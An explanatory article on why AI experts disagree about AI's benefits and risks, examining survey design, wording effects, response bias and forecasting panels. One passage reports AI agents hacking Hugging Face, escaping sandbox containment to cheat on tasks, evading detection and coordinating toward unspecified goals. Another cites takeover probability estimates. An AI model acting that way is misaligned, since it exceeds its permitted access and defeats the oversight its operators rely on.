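# Expert Opinion on AI's Benefits and Risks: Why Specialists Disagree, How They Influence One Another, and How Far to Trust Them

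## What expert opinion about AI consists of

Expert opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of specialists' judgments about what AI can do now, what it will be able to do later, what good and harm will follow, and how governments and companies should respond. An AI specialist, or expert, is someone who researches or builds AI, or who studies its effects professionally. Legislators, journalists and investors rely on these judgments because few of them can examine a leading AI system themselves, and many of their questions are about systems that nobody has built yet.

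Some specialists think AI poses a considerable existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Others regard the idea as science fiction. Several of the most worried also expect AI to cure diseases and speed up science, so labeling them either optimists or pessimists would misdescribe their views.

### Who the specialists are

People who publish AI papers are the easiest specialists to find, because their names are listed by conferences such as NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. An author may have spent years on a narrow problem, such as reading medical scans, and have no professional reason to think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

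Staff at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see new systems before outsiders do. Many also have pay and shares whose value depends on how well those systems sell. The heads of these companies get far more press attention than their staff, and they speak to investors and regulators as well as the public.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems come to act against their makers' intentions and how to prevent it. Some work at AI companies, and others work at universities or non-profits such as LawZero, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is scientific director.

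Economists, policy researchers and forecasters study AI without building it. The forecasters include superforecasters, who may never have trained an AI model but have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic events.

"AI expert" is a loosely defined category. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) required only one accepted paper or one year of postgraduate work in machine learning for an invitation to its survey of AI experts, so both doctoral students and full professors could take part. Specialists also dispute one another's expertise. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at AI companies who talk about catastrophe are not really engineers and come from philosophy or the humanities. How much their background matters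 depends on what they are making claims about.

### Four kinds of claim

When an engineer says that a model can write working software and that governments should tax AI companies, newspapers report both as expert opinion, even though the two claims require very different knowledge.

Skill in building AI systems matters most for judging claims about what current systems do. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such agents do exactly what people have asked of them, and that the fault lay with leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Bengio gives a different account of the incidents of those months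 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He says that agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and worked together toward goals nobody had specified. Someone who has built such agents can test these conflicting accounts by reading the logs, examining how the sandbox worked and comparing the agents' actions with their instructions. This also requires knowledge of cybersecurity, which LeCun complains that many laboratories lack.

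Claims about future systems are harder because no one has worked with those systems. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Paris in September 2026, said large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, are not a viable route to human-like intelligence. He favours a design that builds an internal model of the physical world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, has already begun, though AI does not yet do this on its own. Both men know the engineering thoroughly, but their forecasts differ.

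The next kind of claim concerns AI's consequences for jobs, growth, health and war. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recalls that people expected output to explode and software engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all of a company's code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. Someone who correctly forecast how well models would write code could still have been wrong about what happened to the companies, because predicting that also required knowledge of how organisations work. Narayanan has a thesis to defend and concedes that one precedent guarantees nothing, but he points to a real gap between what models can do and what happens to the companies that use them.

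People often conflate claims about future systems with claims about their consequences. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides a view common among people who work on AI safety into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale, so a specialist can be right about the direction but wrong by decades about the timing.

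The last kind of claim is about what ought to be done, and skill at building AI counts for least here. In 2023 more than 1,100 prominent figures in technology signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said he thought the technology was a near-term existential risk but called a pause "utterly unrealistic". Hinton shared the signatories' fear but disagreed with their remedy. Choosing between their positions requires a view on whether rival countries would also stop and how many years of delayed medical progress a given reduction in danger is worth, and a person can spend a career training models without learning about either.

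Some specialists mark these boundaries themselves. About 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence on risks in 220 pages and makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio chairs the report, but he spoke as an individual researcher when he discussed the prospects for an international agreement in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

### Knowing a science and knowing its effects

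Sociologists have studied this gap in other fields. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Evans proposed sorting expertise into kinds, starting with two. An American Scientist review (2008) of their later book defines contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity. The model case is the ability to run experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise is the ability to understand a field and talk about it competently with its members without being able to do the work. Harry Collins had this kind of expertise himself. After years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, he could follow their disputes but could not have built their detectors.

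Reading papers is not enough to reach that level. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), which outlines the scheme, ranks knowledge from a field's literature lower, because a reader who has only the papers may not know which of them people in the field take seriously. Policy researchers who spend their days among AI engineers may well have interactional expertise in AI, but a columnist who has only read papers probably does not.

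By the same test, an engineer who trains language models has contributory expertise in training them, but may know no more about labour markets than any other newspaper reader. The reverse is true of a labour economist. People with no scientific title can be experts too. Collins and Evans re-examined a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, whose flocks were restricted after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed the hills, which government scientists did not. A nurse or translator who works with AI every day may likewise know things about its effects that its designers have missed.

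Collins and Evans also wanted to separate expertise from political rights, so that being right about a technical question would not give anyone a larger vote on what to do about it. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, on Collins's site, treats the final choice as always political and favors democracies that debate technical matters openly and avoid both populism and rule by technicians. Looking back on their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans describe it as arguing equally against relying too much on science and against unrestrained suspicion of experts.

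Their scheme fits AI imperfectly, because contributory expertise comes from practice and nobody has practised with machines far more capable than people. Every specialist who discusses such machines is extrapolating.

### How the opinions reach the public

In a survey, researchers ask many specialists the same questions and count the answers. Surveys are the only form of expert opinion that can show how common a view is and how widely answers vary, and they can do so only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. The results give little indication of whether any answer is correct, and respondents may have spent less than a minute thinking about a question on the year 2060.

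In a scored forecast, a person states the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date, and someone later compares that probability with the outcome. Over many questions, this shows who tends to be accurate. The method works only for events near and definite enough to check. A forecaster may predict next year's test results for AI models very well and still have no demonstrated skill at predicting the state of the world in 2050.

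Signed statements show that the signatories were willing to endorse a particular wording in public. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no measure, so people with quite different views could sign it. A missing signature does not prove much either, as Hinton's opinion of the pause letter shows.

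Individual remarks in interviews, essays and posts are the most common form of expert opinion. The best give reasons, which survey answers usually lack, but some are nearly empty. When Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing the advance of AI, Elon Musk, who leads the AI developer xAI, answered "Dario is right," which commits him to nothing in particular. Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have, a promise outsiders can check. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that their companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

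Remarks also change as others repeat them. Late in 2026 Hinton told *The Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Tom's Guide dropped "it might be that" from its headline, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

### The range, in a few people

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In late 2026, they hold very different positions on AI's benefits and risks.

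Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that the companies do not know how to keep AI from acting against human interests, and that the Hugging Face incident made him expect trouble sooner. He also called himself an optimist and said the scare might lead to stronger democracies and a better world. Hinton rejects the label "doomer" and believes AI could do great good. He wants an independent authority, like the US drug regulator, to require, before a model is released, statistical evidence that it does more good than harm.

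Amodei runs one of the companies Bengio wants to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can catch up. He does not propose a halt, arguing that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. His company profits if lawmakers accept that argument. This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong.

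Narayanan treats AI as "normal technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, uses the phrase even for inventions as large as electricity and the internet. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he told Mounk that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and a changed economy, and that the change will take decades. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, he says the framework holds unless some sharp break occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

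LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and considers the warnings from company heads destructive. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing the alternative to language models that he recommends, so he too has a commercial stake. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

LeCun and Narayanan are both less worried about AI than Bengio, but for unrelated reasons. LeCun is less worried partly because he thinks language models will not reach human-like intelligence. Narayanan's view rests mainly on a claim about AI's consequences, so most of his reasons would still hold if language models did reach that level, while LeCun would lose one of his main ones.

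### Probabilities, conditions and averages

Many specialists express their views as probabilities, which are degrees of confidence from 0 percent (certain not to happen) to 100 percent (certain to happen). Someone who gives many different events a 15 percent probability is well calibrated if about 15 in every 100 of them occur. No such record can exist for human extinction, and one of the main theses Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* is that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Still, a number lets readers compare one person's view with another's, which the word "serious" does not.

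A conditional forecast is a probability that applies only if something else happens first. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if the laboratories build as fast as they can with no intervention. By takeover he meant that AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens on Earth. Two months earlier he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 percent. The two figures need not conflict, because the 15 percent figure, as reported, is not conditional.

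Suppose a specialist gives AI takeover a 50 percent chance if companies race and a 5 percent chance if they hold back, and thinks a race is 40 percent likely. The specialist's overall forecast is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5, or 23 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report 50, 23 or 5 percent as this person's view. Conditions matter especially with AI because people can change them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the danger as a roll of dice with fixed odds, since it depends on how companies build the systems and how societies govern them.

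Researchers usually summarise a set of forecasts by its median or mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five specialists put a risk at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 15.6 percent. If the highest answer rises from 60 to 90 percent, the mean rises to 21.6 percent but the median stays at 5. The median has another advantage for forecasts of dates, because an answer of "never" can be ranked last but cannot be added to a sum. Neither figure shows how much the specialists disagree. The median would also be 5 percent if all five had answered 5 percent.

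## Checking who was asked and how the question was worded

The most quoted median in the debate about AI is probably the 5 percent chance that it will wipe out humanity. Headlines in January 2024 attributed this estimate to researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Two years later, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. Both figures come from surveys of thousands of people who write AI papers, and the same people could have produced both, because the two teams asked different questions.

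### Two large surveys

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey that produced the 5 percent figure, which is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about AI's dangers would have no special reason to reply. The survey took about 16 minutes, and the team offered everyone $50 to complete it after a small trial showed that the payment substantially raised the response rate.

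AI Impacts showed most questions to random subsets of respondents, which kept the survey short and allowed the team to test different wordings. Because respondents were assigned to versions at random, a large difference between the answers to two versions almost certainly comes from the wording.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed a broader group. They took names from AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. This brought in people from other sciences who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The team wrote to 99,516 randomly chosen authors and paid nobody. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, about three-quarters of them from people at universities and research organizations.

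AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent on two versions of the question and 10 percent on another. The London team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. They sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk made up 3.4 percent.

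Most respondents in both surveys were hopeful. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines could outperform people at every task. In the London survey, 87 percent said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

### Why both figures can be right

Suppose a researcher gives human extinction from AI a 5 percent chance and is nearly certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. This researcher would answer 5 percent if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well write "misinformation" if asked for one main worry. If every AI researcher thought this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 percent and the London team would report that nobody was most worried about existential risk.

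The AI Impacts survey contains evidence for this pattern. Its respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its makers set its goals wrongly ranked seventh.

The 3.4 percent figure can't show how many researchers take extinction seriously. Someone who gave extinction a 5 percent chance might still put it first after multiplying each harm by its probability, but few people are likely to answer a question about their worries that way. A danger can also seem too remote or too far outside one's control to be the main worry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the London team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with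 "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes further than the answers allow, because someone who worries most about misinformation may worry about extinction too.

Only 10.3 percent of the AI Impacts respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the 5 percent median doesn't mean that researchers spend much time thinking about extinction.

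The London figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent. The true total may be lower because the team could put one reply in up to three categories. Twelve percent would be more than the share for malicious use, the largest single category, but combining the various kinds of bad use in the same way gives nearly 25 percent. Karanam concedes that the 3 percent figure leaves out a larger group who worry about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

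### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts used two wordings to ask when machines would outperform people. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to consider only whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

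These dates come from averaging the respondents' forecasts, not from taking a median. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the team fitted a smooth curve through them to show how that person's confidence rises over time. The team then averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50 percent.

The gap of about 70 years is hard to justify, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A machine that does every task better than a person should be able to do every job. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who forecast occupations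 first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would actually use the machines, despite the instruction not to.

A journalist could accurately report either that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people by 2047 or that they expect human jobs to last into the next century. Quoting only one of these forecasts leaves out the gap between them, which is the most interesting part of the result.

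Forecasts even depend on whether people are asked for years or for probabilities. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example by saying how long it would take until machines had a 50 percent chance of doing every task. The other half were given fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and supplied the probabilities. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which is partly why their well-known forecast is 2047.

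Wording also affected the answers about extinction. Each respondent saw one of three versions:

| What the question asked about | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

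Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual made this mistake, but the group's answers are inconsistent. The median was probably higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit should lower the probability, but the median stayed the same. Many people also answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a fairly small share of them change their minds. Although the survey is poor evidence for any exact number, it is good evidence that typical answers lie in the single digits or low teens.

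"Extinction" is also a loose summary of AI Impacts' question, which included futures in which people survive but permanently lose all power. The headlines of January 2024 left this out. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

A more worrying possibility is that people who say 5 percent may mean something far smaller. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, college graduates gave probabilities of existential catastrophe nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who has a one-in-a-million chance in mind, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds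 that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to doubt that people who say 5 percent mean a tiny number, but they are indirect. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a random subset of researchers in a future survey.

### Objections to the questions themselves

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them reflected the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task will eventually exist. Not every researcher accepts that assumption.

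He is right about one important question, which went to every respondent. AI Impacts asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run, assuming someone builds them. The median was 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction and 10 percent for extremely good ones such as a rapid growth in human flourishing. Because both forecasts are conditional, someone who doubts that anyone will ever build such machines should give lower unconditional figures. But the three questions in the table don't assume that the machines will be built, and their medians are no lower.

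Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that its question about extinction didn't specify how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be capable of. This objection is harder to answer, because one respondent may have pictured terrorists using AI to design a virus while another pictured machines seizing power. The median would then combine probabilities of different events. Van Erven also thinks such vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems.

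Grace defends the questions by arguing that the public should know whether most AI researchers see extinction as a real concern. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and the survey proved them wrong. She also argues that every policy on AI rests on guesses about the future, and that thousands of fairly well-informed people often guess better than whichever official has to decide. These arguments support asking the question much more strongly than they support using 5 percent as an estimate of the danger. Grace doesn't use them to defend that estimate, and writes that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

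O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They say that the AI Impacts survey treated its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that such surveys mask the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. This criticism fits the headlines about the survey better than the survey itself, because Grace and colleagues reported a lot of uncertainty and diversity. One respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25 percent chance, and 64 percent gave some chance to both extremely bad and extremely good outcomes. The London question is also limited, since it records only one worry per person and doesn't measure how strong it is.

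Funding is another possible source of bias. Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, paid for the AI Impacts survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as an existential threat. Grace says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the funding went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on this and then bias the questions.

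Nothing suggests that AI Impacts distorted its results. A sponsor's or researcher's interests are more likely to affect which questions get asked. Grace and colleagues report on eleven worrying scenarios but have no matching list of hopeful ones. The London team also has a position. It urges policymakers to stop speculating about future risks and work on those that already trouble the public, and it presents the 3 percent figure as a "corrective" to the focus on existential risk.

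### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts gives its response rate as 15 percent and the London team gives 7.6 percent, but they counted differently. AI Impacts counted everyone who answered at least one question, while the London team counted everyone who started. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are 14 percent for AI Impacts and 5.3 percent (5,318 people) for London. The London survey produced 4,260 usable responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Grace quotes London's rate as 4 percent when she compares it with her own 15 percent, which makes the difference look larger than it should.

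A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, but its results are distorted if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. This distortion is called response bias.

Imagine a team invites 900 researchers to take a survey, of whom 300 are concerned about some risk and 600 are not. If 20 percent of the concerned researchers reply but only 10 percent of the others do, the team receives 60 answers from each group. It reports that half of all researchers are concerned, when the true share is a third.

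The same correction works for any survey. Call the share of concerned people among the respondents *s*, and suppose that concerned people are *k* times as likely to reply as the rest. Each reply from an unconcerned person then stands for *k* times as many researchers as a reply from a concerned one. Counting the unconcerned replies *k* times gives the true share:

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

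If half of the respondents are concerned, and concerned people are 1.5 times as likely to reply as others (*k* = 1.5), the true share of concerned people is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40 percent. If *k* is 2, it is 33 percent. If concerned people are less likely to reply, with a *k* of 0.8, it is 56 percent.

Nobody knows *k* for opinions about AI, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. AI Impacts instead compared public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited, women were 66 percent as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. Grace and colleagues say in the abstract of the journal version that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates these differences.

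Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, guessed that the survey would attract junior people with less email to answer, which fits the shortage of highly cited researchers. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually respond when strangers email her to ask for more work. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, and the median for extinction was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Replies from people in Asia were also somewhat scarce. Respondents who had taken their first degree there gave a higher median, 10 percent, so having too few of them would make the overall figure too low.

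Mitchell also criticized the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not have fixed that, because people who publish only at the ethics conferences never got an invitation.

The best evidence that worried people did not produce the 5 percent median is that AI Impacts found the same median among respondents who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. These respondents seem unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm. Few people quit when they reached the questions on extinction, since 95 percent of those who answered any questions finished the survey. But about 15 percent of the people who opened the survey left without answering any. Dietterich's refusal shows that the content put off at least one skeptic.

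The formula shows which claims would still hold under a moderate bias. In the AI Impacts survey, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be 48 percent, and "most AI researchers" would have to become "almost half". For the true share to be as low as 10 percent, they would have to be about 12 times as likely to reply, which is very hard to believe. The survey therefore supports the claim that a large share of AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it remains uncertain whether they are a majority.

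Response bias cannot explain the gap between the two surveys either. Even if people who worry most about existential risk were half as likely as others to answer the London team, their true share would be 6.6 percent instead of 3.4.

### A panel instead of a sample

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP. The institute recruits prominent people and returns to the same panel with new questions, instead of writing to everyone on a long list of authors. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts answered one round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks (LEAP, 2025). The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

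About a third of the "experts" in headlines about the LEAP panel are policy researchers, and fewer than a quarter are computer scientists. This mix is reasonable for questions about AI's effects on society, but it means that a difference between LEAP and the AI Impacts survey may come from who was asked. LEAP cannot show what the average author of an AI paper thinks, because the institute picked its panelists for their standing.

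The panel also has advantages. Dietterich complained that AI Impacts did not ask people to back up their predictions. LEAP panelists explain theirs, and they wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the rounds that Murphy and colleagues analyzed. Most of the questions will eventually have answers that can be checked. Because the panel continues, the Forecasting Research Institute can repeat a question, as it first did in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

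Even so, one of LEAP's first questions went wrong. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this in November 2025 as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

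Readers soon objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A party that expects 23 percent of the vote does not have a 23 percent chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panelist might give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. That panelist would expect "rapid" to get 26 percent of the votes (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). With other assumptions about the panel, the same 20 percent chance could produce quite different answers.

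The institute accepted the point and had corrected its report by early December. The report now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording: no instrument can measure which scenario has come true, and a vote at least gives it something to score forecasts against. But the correction could not change the answers panelists had already given. At least one admitted to having given a plain probability, and nobody knows how many others did.

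The readers had another complaint that the correction did not settle. In the slowest scenario, AI could already do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a working day. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, and labeling such a future "slow" may have raised people's expectations. The institute replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The dispute concerned one of 18 questions and gives no reason to distrust the others.

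### How old the answers are

The peer-reviewed article on the AI Impacts survey is dated October 2025, but its newest answers are from October 2023. The London paper came out in March 2026 with answers from the summer of 2024. Citing these surveys by publication year makes the opinions look about two years more recent than they are. All the respondents answered long before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

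A new analysis can create the same impression. Tom Adamczewski's *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) applies improved methods and open-source code to the anonymized answers that AI Impacts published. It is a useful check on the original calculations but contains no new opinions.

AI Impacts sent out a later survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". As of January 2026, its blog still listed none. Unless those results have appeared since, the latest AI Impacts figure is still the 5 percent median from autumn 2023.

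### A checklist

Six questions will catch most of the problems in a survey of AI experts.

1. Who could have taken part? Look for the list from which the researchers drew their names, because "AI experts" can mean the authors of a single paper or a panel made up largely of policy researchers.
2. What share replied, and what did the researchers count as a reply? Put the result into the formula above with *k* at 1.5 and at 2, and see whether the claim still stands.
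3. When did people answer? Use the fieldwork date, which is often in the methods section, and ignore the date on the cover.
4. How did the researchers define the main term? In the London survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, but the team gave no definition of AGI, so those who agreed may have had very different machines in mind.
5. What exactly did the question say? Check whether people gave a probability, a top worry or a guess about other people's votes, and whether they had to assume something first.
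6. Who paid for the survey, and who chose the questions? Look for the hopes or fears that nobody asked about.

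## Reading the range of current views on benefits and risks

The newest large surveys of AI specialists ran between autumn 2025 and early July 2026. The specialists' estimates of danger range from less than 1 percent to more than 60 percent, even within a single panel. Much of that gap arises because researchers asked about different events, and the rest because different specialists answered.

Many of the forecasts, both hopeful and fearful, assume one of LEAP's three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scenarios to study the US economy and gives examples of each. If progress is slow, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. If it is moderate, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an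 experienced person five days, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can. If it is rapid, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

### Longer lives and faster growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of LEAP's most recent round on benefits, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. US life expectancy is now 79 years, and the median forecast for 2100 is 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

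Deaths fall by a third even in the slow scenario, so the difference between the scenarios, a little over a million lives a year, is a better guide than the full two million to what the experts think faster AI progress would add. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would matter much in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep deaths high. Several others thought AI might reduce poverty itself.

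Advanced economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for two decades. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects 5 percent growth in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. Developing economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, and the median forecast for them in 2050 is close to 6 percent, a smaller gain. Some panelists argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, cutting off the route that workers in poorer countries have taken to more productive jobs.

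The institute also asked experts to estimate how much money US adult users would want, on average, to give up AI chatbots for a month. The median expert's estimate was about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users pull this average up, so a typical user would probably accept much less.

Panelists did not expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The world's average score on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, and none exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Panelists pointed out that the score had hardly changed after the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic either. It may also change little after a large improvement, so the flat forecast is weak evidence that AI's benefits would disappoint people.

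### What economists expect

Economists make up little more than a fifth of LEAP's experts. Karger and colleagues recruited economists directly, along with staff at AI companies and policy researchers, between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or about 3 percent, finished the survey. Removing people who did not meet their criteria left 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. The answers therefore come from a small and unusually willing minority, though they had time to think about their answers.

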